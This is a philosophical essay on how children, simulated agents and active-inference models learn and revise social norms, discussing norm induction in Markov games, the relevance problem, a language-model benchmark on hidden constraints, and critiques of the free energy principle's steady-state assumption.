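At around one year of age, children expect people to use words and objects correctly, and at two or three they start to protest when people don't. They also tend to see norms where there are none, which psychologists call promiscuous normativity. In experiments by Schmidt and colleagues, children watched an adult perform an arbitrary but purposeful action with an object, then protested when someone else left the action out. In one study, they protested after seeing the action only once. Children did not protest if the adult had presented the action as an accident. In related experiments, children did not object when people broke the rules of a game outside the game.

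*From regularity to normativity* argues that this is what we should expect if children turn learned regularities into predictions and act to keep them true. It compares the effect to mere exposure, the tendency to like things more after seeing them repeatedly. Adults, too, confuse what is common with what is right. In one study, the more common people thought behaviours such as drink-driving were, the more acceptable they judged them to be. (One could also explain this correlation the other way round, since people who approve of drink-driving may know more drivers who do it.)

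According to the main rival theory, children have an innate faculty for detecting norms. The article's objection is that such a faculty should distinguish norms from mere regularities, which young children fail to do. The result about accidents is harder for the article's own account to explain, because the child sees much the same movement whether or not the adult meant it. The article's proposed explanation is that children learn that accidents seldom recur, so they do not expect one to be repeated.

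An experiment could test this reply by having an adult fumble and drop the same block every time she plays a game. If children enforce whatever they have learned to predict, they should protest when another player holds on to the block. If they don't protest, they are probably tracking what adults are trying to do, and prediction alone won't explain their protests in other situations.

### Norms without regularities, and regularities without norms

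One objection to deriving norms from regularities is that people accept some norms before there is any regularity to learn. In Fiji, respected "wise women" shape the norms about what pregnant women should eat, and one of them could in principle introduce a rule that nobody had ever followed. *From regularity to normativity* replies that people learn whose behaviour is informative, partly by noticing whom others watch, and give that behaviour high precision. A single act or remark from such a person can then change a learner's predictions as much as a large number of observations of ordinary people.

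The reply is plausible for the wise women, because anyone could establish their reputation before they said anything about food. But it would explain very little if theorists inferred high precision only from the fact that people had adopted a norm.

In other cases there is a regularity but no norm. The United States has more public shootings than many other countries, but this doesn't make Americans approve of them. The article replies to this objection that shootings conflict with a firmer expectation of public safety. Similarly, a pupil who comes to expect bullying doesn't try to bring it about, because he also expects friendship and approval. But the article accepts part of the objection, and maintains that almost any robust regularity will have some effect on what a group tolerates. It cites evidence that repeated exposure to violence makes people less disturbed by it. However, people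 can become less disturbed by something without finding it more acceptable, as when a surgeon gets used to the sight of blood but disapproves of stabbing as much as before.

Colombo (2020), in *Maladaptive social norms, cultural progress, and the free-energy principle*, raises a related problem for *Thinking through other minds* (2020), which explains culture in terms of the free energy principle. He argues that the principle equates how good an outcome is for an organism with how probable it is. Complying with a norm would then always be good for people, but some norms plainly harm those who follow them. *From regularity to normativity* avoids this conclusion by allowing that harmful norms can spread through sheer regularity or the influence of prestigious people. It still needs to explain how people recognise a norm as harmful once they expect it. Presumably, as with shootings, the norm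 conflicts with some firmer expectation, such as that of staying healthy.

### Inferring rules from what people give up

A more sophisticated learner would consider why people behave as they do. If a neighbour leaves the apples on your tree alone, this suggests there may be a rule about property only if the neighbour is hungry, since a well-fed one might not want them anyway.

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, built agents that reason in this way. A Markov game runs in steps, and at each step the players' actions change a shared situation and earn them rewards. Oldenburg and Tan define a norm, v, as a function that takes an agent's history of behaviour, h, and returns 1 if the agent has violated the norm and 0 if it has complied. They subtract the expected cost of violations from the ordinary reward,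 R:

R′ = R − Σ P(v) C(v) v(h)

The sum is over all candidate norms. P(v) is the agent's confidence that a norm is in force, and C(v) is its aversion to breaking that norm. The agents have to discover what the norms are, but the designers build in the motivation to comply by choosing C(v).

The agents live among apple fields next to a river. They earn reward by eating apples, which grow back faster where more are left and more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Each agent has a territory, which is only a marking on the ground. Three experienced agents, a cleaner, a farmer and an "egalitarian", follow two prohibitions and three obligations. For example, agents must not enter someone else's territory to take apples, and the cleaner must clean the river within 20 steps if it is more than 30 per cent polluted. A learner watches them for 300 steps and must work out which of 68 candidate norms are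 in force. Oldenburg and Tan ran each condition 13 times.

The learner assumes that everyone shares the same norms and pursues their own interests within them. Suppose a hungry agent would take an apple from foreign territory with probability 0.8 if this were allowed and 0.1 if it were forbidden. Each time the learner sees an agent leave such an apple, it multiplies the odds of a prohibition by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. Starting from a confidence of 5 per cent, it reaches 19 per cent after one observation and 96 per cent after four, which is above the 95 per cent level at which Oldenburg and Tan count a norm as learned. If it then sees a single theft, its confidence drops to 73 per cent.

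On average, the learner had acquired 83 per cent of the five norms by the end. It found most of them within the 300 steps, whereas earlier agents that learned through trial and error took millions. But only 32 per cent of the norms it accepted were in force. For example, it concluded that it must not move when the river was more than 55 per cent dirty. The other agents never did so, but only because regular cleaning kept the river from getting that dirty. Like the children in the experiments on arbitrary actions, the learner mistook a by-product of what others did for a rule. It also underrated a real norm, the farmer's obligation to pay the cleaner in apples. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to do this and often failed, and the learner's average confidence in the norm was only 0.4 at the end.

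In this environment, the agents' combined reward kept rising and most of the fields stayed productive when the norms were in force. Without the norms, the fields quickly dried up.

Another experiment tested whether norms pass from one generation to the next. Six agents, two in each role, lived for a fixed number of steps, and a novice replaced each one that died. The prohibition on overpicking apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations did not reliably survive even when agents lived for 600. Each obligation applied to only one role, so a novice might have a single older agent to learn it from. The agents also drew a new sample of norms to follow every ten steps, so they sometimes dropped a task halfway through, and novices saw the obligation carried out even less often. When the group stopped cleaning the river, it did so through drift, since nothing had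 counted against cleaning it.

Oldenburg and Tan also started three agents with no established norms. The agents tried out possible norms, took one another's behaviour as evidence and converged on a shared set without punishment. Many of these norms served no purpose. This follows from the learner's main assumption, because if every agent complies tentatively and takes the others' compliance as a sign that they know the norm, the group can adopt a rule that nobody had a reason to adopt. *Social norms as an interactive process* reports a similar effect in a different simulation, where agents with a stronger tendency to conform could misjudge what others really wanted and disagree about what the norm was. This did not necessarily happen when they did not assume that others were conforming too.

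When the learner observes a theft, it becomes less confident that theft is forbidden. It revises its belief about which norms other agents follow, but does not evaluate whether a norm is worth following. Oldenburg and Tan say their agents "passively learn existing norms", whereas people also think about what a norm is for, decide when to follow it and adapt it to new circumstances.

### Agents that add to the conventions they learn

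Nomura and Horii (2026), in *Social Reality Construction via Active Inference*, simulated agents that can reshape what they learn. The agents make objects, show them to neighbours and communicate about how to interpret them. Each object is a pair of numbers, and each interpretation is a set of four. The agents are somewhat like potters who describe each pot by its height and width and gradually come to agree with their neighbours about what kind of pot it is.

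Each agent has a measure, D, of how far its interpretation of an object departs from what its dealings with its neighbours lead it to expect. When the agent learns, it minimises

F = D − ln p(o | z)

When it makes a new object, it minimises

G = −D − ln p(o | z)

Here o is the object and z the interpretation, and both formulas use averages over the interpretations the agent considers likely. The last term penalises objects that the agent's model cannot account for. D has opposite signs in the two formulas, so an agent moves towards its neighbours when it learns and away from them when it makes things. An agent can also replace an object in its memory with one from a neighbour, and is more likely to do so if the neighbour's object has a lower G.

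The simulation had 14 agents in two groups of seven, with a few links between the groups, and ran for 5,000 steps. Each agent made six objects per step. Within the first 2,000 steps, agents in the same group came to interpret objects similarly, while the two groups' interpretations diverged. Three agents with links to both groups interpreted objects in ways that stayed between the two. At first, the objects also became more alike within each group. After about step 1,500, individual agents began to make objects unlike any their group had made before.

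Nomura and Horii compared this with runs in which agents neither made objects nor adopted those of others, using five random starts for each version. They measured how well the pattern of similarities among remembered objects matched the pattern among the agents' interpretations. The match stayed at about 0.65 or above when agents could create objects, but declined steadily after step 500 when they couldn't. Nomura and Horii conclude that agents shape the objects around them to fit their shared interpretations, and these objects then shape the interpretations. Since the comparison removed making and adopting together, it does not show how much each contributed.

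Unlike the apple-field learner, the agents in this model contribute to the practice they are learning, as people do in social life. But the model represents conventions and explains little about norms in the stricter sense, because no agent treats an unusual object as a mistake, either its own or another's. Nomura and Horii describe the norm as something an outside observer would identify, although the shared pattern does constrain what agents do next. The agents depart from convention because the formula favours novelty, so they would do so even if the convention served everyone well. They cannot revise a convention on the grounds that it is bad. The network of contacts is also fixed, and Nomura and Horii acknowledge that the model cannot produce a wholesale change in how agents interpret the world.

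### Regarding an act as wrong

An agent can predict what others will do, conform, and punish those who don't, without regarding anything as wrong. A parking attendant can predict where people will leave their cars, park legally herself and fine people who don't, while thinking the restrictions pointless. Conversely, a woman in a corrupt town may be quite sure that bribery is wrong even though she expects officials to ask for bribes, pays them because she has no choice, and is in no position to punish anyone.

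*From regularity to normativity* answers the demand for a further explanation of norms by drawing on a philosophical tradition, associated with Robert Brandom, in which an act is wrong because people treat it as wrong. People can do this through bodily and emotional reactions, without consciously judging or saying that the act is wrong, provided that these reactions amount to a disposition to sanction whoever does it. On this view, if we described all of a person's reactions in enough detail, there would be nothing left to explain.

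The reply works well for both cases if we consider how each woman would react in other circumstances. The attendant walks past badly parked cars on her day off and feels no discomfort when her own meter runs out. She sanctions drivers because she is paid to. The woman in the corrupt town would refuse to pay if she safely could, and would be ashamed if her son took a bribe. Her reactions to her own conduct matter most to whether she has a normative commitment. The sense of should could supply some of these reactions, but only where other people's expectations support the norm, and in this town they support bribery.

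Her reactions must therefore come from a firm expectation that officials will be honest, which she keeps even though events contradict it every week. Active inference treats such an expectation as a preference. But she may also firmly prefer polite officials without thinking that a brusque one has wronged her. The article would separate norms from preferences by how widely people share them, but by that test her expectation of honesty would not count as a norm if most of her neighbours have come to accept bribery.

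Enforcement also affects the evidence people have for their expectations. A prediction that keeps coming true normally deserves more confidence, but people who enforce a prediction help make it come true. In a school where everyone collects money for the bully, hardly anyone refuses to pay, so the pupils grow more confident each week that others will pay. Their being right about this doesn't show whether they should be collecting the money. To judge that, they need another standard, such as the expectation that everyone gets to eat lunch. If the pupils stop because they notice classmates going hungry, they are responding to a reason against the practice and have come close to revising a norm, even if they couldn't explain that reason to anyone else. If the payments gradually die out after the bully changes schools, their standard has only drifted.

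## What a fixed internal model cannot do

The pupils who stop collecting money for the bully do so because classmates are going hungry. They can make this change only because they still expect everyone to eat lunch. Whether an agent can revise a norm therefore depends on which parts of its model can change. A model can be fixed in at least four ways, and each prevents a different change of norm.

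### Four kinds of fixity

*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) divides a model into hidden states, parameters and a causal network, which specifies the variables and how they influence one another. Beliefs about the states change all the time. The newcomer in the lift will notice whether today's riders are at ease even if nothing else in her model ever changes.

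If her parameters are frozen, the numbers in her tables can't change, including the 0.3 probability that riders will be at ease when she stands near them. She then can't learn that people in her new city don't mind standing close together. As a result, she can't revise any rule she follows for the sake of something else, such as keeping half a metre away so that nobody feels crowded.

Fixed prior preferences prevent her from changing what she is trying to achieve, just as they keep the rider who enjoys unsettling strangers from reforming. Many artificial agents are in a similar position. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) points out that such an agent evaluates its own behaviour, including its delayed effects, but by a reward function that comes from outside.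 The agent can change its conduct completely without changing what counts as success.

An agent whose model has a fixed set of states and variables cannot hold a norm about anything the model does not represent. If the newcomer's model represents only the other riders' comfort, she cannot hold a norm about infection or about letting wheelchair users in first.

A fixed learning rule is easier to overlook, because an agent that has one may still be learning all the time. Suppose the newcomer learns by counting encounters and gives each the same weight. A colleague then tells her that people who hate crowds take the stairs, so those she sees in the lift are a biased sample. This should make her trust her counts less, but her rule can only add encounters, so she cannot use the remark to revise her standard for what counts as evidence against a norm.

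### What twenty rides can change

Suppose the 0.3 for standing near comes from ten encounters, 3 with riders at ease and 7 with riders who were uneasy. For the next few weeks the lift is often full, and on 20 rides the newcomer has no choice but to stand near someone. On 18 of them, the others are at ease. That makes 21 good encounters out of 30, a probability of 0.7, and she can work out the risk again:

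Near: 0.7 ln(0.7 / 0.9) + 0.3 ln(0.3 / 0.1) ≈ 0.15 nats

The risk of the alternative has fallen from 1.03, while the risk of standing apart is still 0.04. Once she has a choice again, her chance of standing apart is therefore about 53 per cent instead of 73. With frozen parameters, it would have stayed at 73 per cent however many people had smiled at her.

Her preference for ease is still 0.9, and standing apart still scores slightly better. She has learned that distance matters less than she thought, and so has revised a means. Footage from a ceiling camera would suggest that she had nearly given up a norm about distance, but the model contains no such norm. Keeping her distance is only something the calculation tends to produce, so she has no old standard to look back on as mistaken. If she had held "keep your distance" as a norm for the sake of other people's ease, she would now have a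 good reason to relax it, much as the knapper had a reason to change her idea of a good edge.

### A norm about something the model leaves out

Now suppose that closeness matters because of infection. The norm she needs is to stand apart during an outbreak and to stand wherever she likes at other times. But every parameter in her model is a probability about how the riders feel or look, so none of them represents whether there is an outbreak.

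Nothing in the formula for G represents infection, so no parameter setting can make her choice depend on it. If she sees the same faces on two mornings, one during an outbreak and one when nobody is ill, the model receives the same observations and gives risks of 0.15 and 0.04 and a 53 per cent chance of standing apart on both. More rides can't help, because they only change the parameters. Different parameters would give a different percentage, but it would still be the same on both mornings.

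She might still keep her distance during an outbreak if the other riders had heard about it and disliked having her close, but she would be responding to their faces rather than to the infection. If only 2 of the next 20 close encounters went well, her total would be 23 good ones out of 50, and she would stand apart about 64 per cent of the time. Suppose the riders then tired of being careful while the infection was as common as ever. If 18 of another 20 close encounters went well, her chance of standing apart would fall back to about 57 per cent, whereas someone who had learned about the infection would have stayed away.

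She would not necessarily find out that her model lacked something. A standard way to compare models is by their evidence, and Da Costa and colleagues write the logarithm of the evidence as accuracy minus complexity, where complexity measures how far beliefs have to move from the prior to fit the data. Adding a variable for infection would raise the evidence only if it improved accuracy by more than any complexity it added. But people usually fall ill days after the ride, out of her sight, so knowing about infection need not help her predict faces in the lift. Modellers have methods for adding variables, but if her only data are faces, she has no reason based on the evidence to add this one.

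### Which facts matter?

A modeller could add infection to the model by hand, but next week it may matter that a passenger has a guide dog or that the cabin is close to its weight limit. A list of twenty such facts, each true or false, allows just over a million combinations. Even with the list, the newcomer would not know which of the twenty facts affect where she should stand this morning.

Early AI researchers faced a related difficulty, the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. An action leaves most things unchanged, and a program that reasons in logic needs an efficient way to represent this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, that technical problem is now "more-or-less solved". Philosophers also use the name for the broader question of how any reasoner knows what it can ignore.

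Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, call this the relevance problem. For an agent that plans from an internal model in changing surroundings, they write, "Everything the system knows is of possible relevance." The agent has to find what is actually relevant without searching through everything it knows. Active inference does not remove this difficulty, because an agent needs candidate policies before it can score them, and the possible actions are endless. Kiverstein and colleagues say that most active inference models have avoided the problem by specifying the search space in advance. The lift model does this too. The newcomer can choose only between two places to stand, so she cannot consider the stairs, which might be the best choice in an outbreak.

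Kiverstein and colleagues' own solution relies on the self-sustaining habits that enactivists study. An agent with such habits meets a situation that its past dealings have already organised around what helps or disturbs those habits, so it doesn't have to start from a neutral list of facts and work out which ones matter. A regular passenger, for example, notices the buttons and the gap by the wall, and never has to decide to ignore the colour of the floor. Kiverstein and colleagues leave formal models of such an agent to future research.

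They also claim only that agents of this kind will *typically* avoid ill-defined problems, but the atypical cases are the ones that matter for revision. When an infection arrives, the passenger still attends by habit to the buttons and the gap. If relevance comes from her history with lifts, the infection will be irrelevant to her until it disrupts that history. So habit explains how people apply an old norm without effort much better than it explains how a new kind of fact can come to count against one.

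Rafiee and Sutton instead hold that no internal model can capture a world so much larger than the agent, so the agent has to keep interacting with the world and correcting itself. Their example, borrowed from Goddu and colleagues, is a system that has learned the sequence of colours at a traffic light. It predicts the next colour well until the light breaks, and then it has no other knowledge to use. With further interaction, the newcomer would certainly have more chances to find out that her model is incomplete, but she would not learn from it which of the many things she then noticed were relevant to where she stood.

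### Have large learned models weakened the problem?

The lift model is easy to criticise because somebody chose its two states. Nobody writes down a list of variables for a large language model, which learns from an enormous amount of text about lifts, infections and nearly everything else. In *The Metaphysics We Train*, Shakeri (2026) sets out the argument that this answers the old objection, but does not accept it. Language models use a mechanism called attention, which scores how relevant other available words are to each word. It converts the scores into weights with the same softmax function that turned the newcomer's scores into choices. The model learns this scoring in training, so nobody needs to supply rules about which facts matter, or further rules about when those rules apply.

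A question that spread online in February 2026 became an informal test of this claim. The user wants to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that the man who posted the question had tried it on four chat assistants, and all of them said to walk, although the car has to be there. Many readers connected the mistake with the frame problem.

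A model that says "drive" may not have thought of the car either, since it may just favour driving. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions that differ by a small edit. In one pair, a couch too heavy to carry becomes a lamp. They subtracted how often a model chose the more demanding action when the hidden constraint was absent from how often it did so when the constraint applied. A model that always responded to the constraint would score 1, and one that ignored it would score 0. The best of ten models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.876, while the human raters scored 0.867. The other nine ranged from 0.41 to 0.84. (The raters' score is somewhat flattering, because the same ratings decided which questions went into the test.)

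These results suggest that learning from text has weakened the relevance problem. Nobody told the models which unstated facts to consider, and they usually found the right one. They did worst when some object had to be at the destination, as in the original question. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose to drive only 46 per cent of the time on average. Li and colleagues also varied the distance to the car wash for seven models whose internal probabilities they could read. The preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. Needing to bring the car made the models more likely to drive at every distance, but it should have made the distance irrelevant. Li and colleagues tested the commercial models as they stood in July 2026, and later ones may do better.

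*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests 12 models on 1,145 questions that hide an impossibility among distracting numbers, such as a plan to carry water in a slotted spoon. The best model avoided the trap 54.8 per cent of the time. That figure is a poor guide to everyday performance, because Wu and colleagues kept the questions that made a model fail. Some models noticed the trap but went along with the task anyway. When asked about the same facts without the task, they could often supply the missing knowledge. In such cases a system has the relevant fact but does not use it to decide what to do, which is close to the problem that Kiverstein and colleagues describe.

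An enactivist could take this as support. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) argues that adding information to a model's context window, the text it can consider at one time, misses the point because relevance arises in activity. Many of the failing models did indeed have no lack of information. But DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has no body or way of life to maintain, did about as well as the raters. If relevance depended on having these, its score would be very hard to explain.

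Shakeri objects that attention calculates relevance without anything mattering to the system, which cannot question the objective it optimises. His argument is an interpretation based on the philosopher Martin Heidegger and offers no experiment, but it points to a real limit of the car-wash tests. Each question supplies a goal, and the hidden fact matters because of that goal. Infection bears on where the newcomer should stand only if she cares whether people fall ill. Give the rider who likes to unsettle strangers a perfect model of infection, and he will use it to find out when standing close is most frightening. A richer set of variables can't produce a new norm if the agent's preferences give it no reason to use them. (Deployed models usually have frozen weights as well.)

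### When nothing stays still

Wittgenstein gives a reason to doubt that an agent should be able to change every part of its model. In the *Philosophical Investigations*, he imagines someone who writes "S" in a diary whenever he has a certain sensation, and who can check the entries only against his own impression that it is the same sensation again. In that case, Wittgenstein says, "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", so it makes no sense to talk about being right.

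The lift model can show how this happens. Go back to the newcomer's original counts, 3 good encounters out of 10 for standing near, and suppose that she now learns her preferences by counting too. She starts with 9 eased encounters and 1 uneasy one, which gives the familiar 0.9. The lift is then so crowded that she has to stand near others on 20 rides, and 18 of them go badly. Her forecast of ease when she stands near falls to 5 in 30, or 0.17. Her preference for ease falls to 11 in 30, or 0.37. The risks are now

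Near: 0.17 ln(0.17 / 0.37) + 0.83 ln(0.83 / 0.63) ≈ 0.10 nats

Apart: 0.80 ln(0.80 / 0.37) + 0.20 ln(0.20 / 0.63) ≈ 0.39 nats

When the crowds go away, she will stand near strangers 57 per cent of the time, up from 27 per cent before the 20 rides, because riders kept showing her that they disliked it. Her preference follows whatever happens, so their unease now hardly counts against anything she does. If her preference had stayed at 0.9, the same rides would have lowered her chance of standing near strangers from 27 per cent to 19.

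This is a crude way to learn preferences, but any method that moves the standard towards whatever the agent observes will have the same weakness to some extent.

People can break a standard even if it changes over time. Sleeve fashions change every few years, but a tailor can still cut a sleeve too short for that year's fashion. He can make this mistake because the fashion doesn't change to fit the sleeve he has just cut.

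### The dilemma, and standards that change at different speeds

We can now state the difficulty as an argument:

1. An agent can break a standard only if the standard does not move along with the conduct it is supposed to judge.
2. An agent can revise a standard only if the standard can change.
3. A change of standard is a revision, and not drift, only if something counted against the old standard, and it takes another standard for anything to count against one.
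4. An agent whose standards are all fixed can therefore make mistakes but never revise a standard, while an agent whose standards all follow its experience can do neither.

The second half of premise 3 is the easiest part to dispute, because a strong enough reaction to one case might seem to count against a rule by itself. Wittgenstein's architect, for example, feels that a door is wrong without consulting any further standard. But he would feel the same if he had merely grown used to taller doors. His reaction is a reason to change the rule only if reacting well differs from reacting out of habit, and that difference is another standard.

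Other people could supply what premise 1 requires. A community's custom hardly changes when one member stands too close to others, so she can still be wrong by that custom even if her own sense of the right distance has shifted. This helps with individual mistakes, but a whole community can change together, as the pupils did when they all began to collect money for the bully.

The natural solution is to let the parts of a model change at different speeds. The newcomer changes her position within seconds, her forecasts over dozens of rides, and her preferences over years. She can then judge each by something slower: her position by her forecasts and preferences, and her rules of thumb by what she wants them to achieve. In *On Certainty*, Wittgenstein compares some of our convictions to a river-bed, which guides the water but also shifts, much more slowly.

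Suppose her preference for ease rests on 1,000 remembered encounters instead of 10, and 900 of them were good. After the 20 crowded rides, the preference is still 0.88, and she stands apart about 79 per cent of the time when she can. She has learned that people dislike having her close, and she still treats this as a reason to keep away. The same arrangement would let her stand closer if the rides went well, so she can both make mistakes and correct a rule.

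However, if the crowding lasts for 2,000 rides and nine in ten go badly, her preference for ease will be 1,100 in 3,000, or 0.37, the same as the fast learner's after 20 rides. Learning more slowly has delayed the drift but has not turned it into revision. A standard that changes slowly is also not necessarily a good one, since prejudices often outlast the friendships that ought to correct them.

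Sometimes a single event should also overrule something slow. Suppose a passenger faints in a packed cabin, and the newcomer decides that afternoon that she has been wrong for years about how full a lift should be. By her counts, this was one bad ride among thousands. One could say that she was relying on a still slower standard, her concern for other people's health, but then the same question arises about that concern. The slowest standard of all has nothing slower to answer to, so it either never changes or drifts. (Some critics think the free energy principle assumes an unchanging bottom layer of this kind, in the form of a steady state.)

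Perhaps no single standard is the slowest to change, and several that change at about the same speed correct one another. Her concern for health could outweigh her wish to keep everyone comfortable on one occasion and give way to it on another. People's values seem to work somewhat like this, but the model would need a way other than comparing speeds to decide which concern should give way.

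## Does the free energy principle assume an agent that never changes?

The best-known version of the free energy principle assumes that organisms settle into a steady state. Critics argue that this makes a fundamental part of the agent unchangeable. If they are right, an organism could return to what is normal for it but could never acquire a new normal. Defenders reply that the critics misread the assumption, or that newer versions of the principle do without it.

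### What stays constant in a steady state

A system in a steady state can be very active, as long as the probability of finding it in each of its states stays constant. Suppose an infant is always either resting or crawling. If she is resting, there is a 20 per cent chance that she will be crawling a minute later, and if she is crawling, there is a 40 per cent chance that she will be resting. In the long run she crawls a third of the time, because at that rate she starts crawling as often as she stops. She keeps switching, but the probability of finding her crawling stays at one third and the probability of finding her resting stays at two thirds.

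Over time, the state of such a system also comes to depend very little on its earlier states. If the infant is crawling at ten o'clock, the probability that she is crawling at five past is 34 per cent. If she is resting at ten o'clock, it is 33 per cent. Someone who sees her at five past can therefore learn almost nothing about what she was doing at ten.

In *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019), Friston considers systems that "converge to an invariant set of states" if they run for long enough. The probability of the system being in each state is then constant, so he can use these probabilities to describe how the system moves. Part of that motion returns the system towards its more probable states after a disturbance, as sweating cools an overheated body towards its usual temperature. Bogotá points out in *Where There is Life There is Mind… And Free Energy Minimisation?*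 that the steady-state probabilities serve as prior preferences in this version of the principle. If they can't change, the outcomes the organism acts to bring about can't change either.

### The argument from history

Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer (2022), in *Laying down a forking path*, argue that this assumption is incompatible with enactivism. Their first two premises, taken from Friston and his co-authors, are that the principle applies to systems that converge on a steady state and that the probabilities in a steady state do not change with time.

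Their next premise concerns adaptivity, a system's capacity to avert tendencies that would end it. They argue that if a system's present laws are taking it toward the edge of viability, it can survive only by changing a parameter, a constraint or the set of variables that describes it. Any of these changes can alter the probabilities of its states. For example, if the infant's legs grow stronger and her chance of stopping falls from 40 to 10 per cent a minute, she will crawl two thirds of the time instead of one third. An adaptive agent therefore leaves its steady state, and a theory that assumes the steady state cannot describe that change.

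Di Paolo and colleagues call such changes historical, and find them in embryo growth, acquired immunity, recovery from injury and learning to drive. Their stated conclusion is about history, but they think the same changes can also give a person new norms. For example, a potter learns from handling clay what counts as ready to shape, and begins to notice cues she used to ignore. A theory that describes her as processing information about clay presupposes a standard for which information matters, and the enactivists want to explain how she acquired that standard.

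They call the conflict over steady states an incompatibility, meaning that nobody can hold both sets of assumptions as they stand. They allow that a new version of the principle might remove the conflict, and they don't claim to have an impossibility proof.

The premise about adaptivity is the most doubtful. Whether something changes its parameters or only its state depends partly on how a modeller describes it. In the playroom model, the infant's chance of stopping is a parameter. If a modeller added her leg strength as a variable, with a rule for how it grows with exercise, her improvement would be a change of state under fixed laws. Enactivists treat the bacterium that tumbles more often when sugar gets scarcer as a standard example of adaptivity, yet it also seems to follow one unchanging rule.

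This objection shows that an adaptive agent could have fixed laws, but it doesn't show that the agent is in a steady state. Suppose a modeller includes both a crawling stage and a walking stage from the start, and gives a crawler a 1 per cent chance each day of becoming a walker. Walkers never go back to crawling as their usual way of getting about. The laws are fixed, but the only steady state is one in which the crawling stage has a probability of zero. It describes the walker that the infant will become and leaves out how she becomes one. (A model of her whole life would have an even less helpful steady state, since she would be dead in it.)

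Di Paolo and colleagues consider a similar defence that treats a whole life as one large steady state made up of smaller regimes. The philosopher Andy Clark had suggested something like this for insects that undergo metamorphosis, though he noticed that it fit poorly with the steady-state assumption. Di Paolo and colleagues reply that it would make everything a person does statistically routine. That might fit a commuter who switches between driving and walking at a steady rate, but it doesn't fit her learning to drive, which happens only once.

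A defender could instead say that only the smaller regimes are steady, and that people sometimes move to new ones. Di Paolo and colleagues answer that this doesn't explain the moves, or which norms guide an agent during them. Those norms can't come from the principle, because nothing guarantees that the agent minimises free energy between one steady state and the next.

### From crawling to walking

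Some active inference models have several levels that change at different speeds. A model of reading, for instance, can represent letters within words and words within sentences. One might hope to represent a child's development in the same way, as a very slow sequence that contains many fast ones.

Di Paolo and colleagues doubt this because of how infants move from crawling to walking. A model that tracks the order in which an infant's muscles work during crawling does not by itself generate the different order needed for walking. They say it can at most track the new pattern and reconstruct it once the infant walks steadily enough.

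The case also shows why a fixed distribution is a poor standard for someone who is learning. Suppose a child is upright on two feet 1 per cent of the time at nine months and 40 per cent of the time at two years. The surprise of being upright falls from 4.6 nats to 0.9. Under the first distribution, standing is a deviation she should correct by getting back down on her hands and knees, whereas under the second it is normal. Neither distribution gives her a reason to replace it with the other, and if she always returned to her most probable postures, she would get very little practice at walking.

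But an infant cares about more than postures. She may want a toy on the sofa, and she can go on wanting it while she changes how she reaches it, just as the flint knapper who discovers a better edge still wants an axe that cuts. An agent with a lasting preference for reaching things could therefore pass from crawling to walking without changing that preference. It would need a model that could come to include walking, which is hard if the model has a fixed set of variables. The newcomer had the same difficulty with infection.

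### Living things without a constant pattern

Kathryn Nave argues in *A Drive to Survive* (2025) that living things have no constant pattern to preserve. This criticism is more radical because it applies to adults in everyday life as much as to growing infants.

Di Paolo and colleagues accept one kind of constancy. They distinguish an organism's structure, its actual parts and the relations between them, from its organisation, the way its processes produce and sustain one another. A dog's structure changes greatly as it grows from a puppy into an adult and then ages, but its organisation persists as long as it lives. A steady state describes the probabilities of structural states. It isn't equivalent to organisation, because a crystal also settles into a lasting form but doesn't regenerate the processes that produced it. An animal also doesn't regulate its organisation as it regulates its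 temperature, because temperature varies by degree, while an animal either has the organisation of a living thing or doesn't.

Nave had already raised a related problem in a 2022 commentary, which Kiverstein and colleagues discuss. She describes organisms as unstable structures "stabilized only via their own ceaseless activity", with matter constantly passing through them. A modeller must know which processes belong to an organism before drawing a Markov blanket around it, and the mathematics does not provide that knowledge.

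Kiverstein and colleagues reply that Nave's description fits the enactive idea of autonomy perfectly. Like van Es and Kirchhoff, they would model autonomy as a network of Markov blankets. Such a model may show how to represent an organism's organisation once someone has identified its processes, but Nave's objection was about identifying them. Bogotá comes close to conceding her point, arguing that the modeller should first use enactive ideas to find which processes make up the organism and only then draw a blanket in the model.

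A living thing can have standards even if it has no constant pattern. A dog's needs change over the years, for example, but it can still eat food that is wrong for its needs at the time.

### How few systems fit the mathematics

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) examined whether even very simple systems meet the principle's assumptions. They chose systems with weakly interacting parts, governed by linear equations with random noise. They could calculate the consequences exactly for these systems, without simulation.

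One assumption is that whenever a system and its surroundings affect each other only through sensing and acting, the sensory and active states form a Markov blanket. Suppose two riders in a lift influence each other's moods only through their faces and movements. If these formed a Markov blanket, someone who could see both riders now would learn nothing more about one's mood from hearing about the other's. But if one rider trod on the other's foot ten seconds ago, both may still be upset behind neutral faces, so their moods remain correlated in a way their faces no longer show. Aguilera and colleagues find that, in general, influences that travel back and forth over time can create such correlations, so that the sensory and active states don't form a Markov blanket.

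A system in a steady state can keep circulating among equally probable states, like a marble circling the inside of a bowl. Physicists call this motion solenoidal flow, and the derivation also assumes that it does not link the inside of the system to the outside. Aguilera and colleagues found that systems satisfy both assumptions only within a very narrow range of parameters, where the agent and its surroundings affect each other symmetrically. But enactivists consider interactional asymmetry one of the requirements for agency.

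The remaining problem is that the derivation treats how a system changes on average, when its blanket is in a given state, as a guide to how the system's expected state will change. Across all the times an infant stands holding the edge of a sofa, she may on average move slowly along it. But if she has just fallen, she sits down, and if she has just managed a good step, she lets go. Nobody could predict her next move from the average, because it leaves out what happened before. Aguilera and colleagues compare this to the claim that a population's behaviour maximises fitness on average, which is little help in predicting what any one animal will do.

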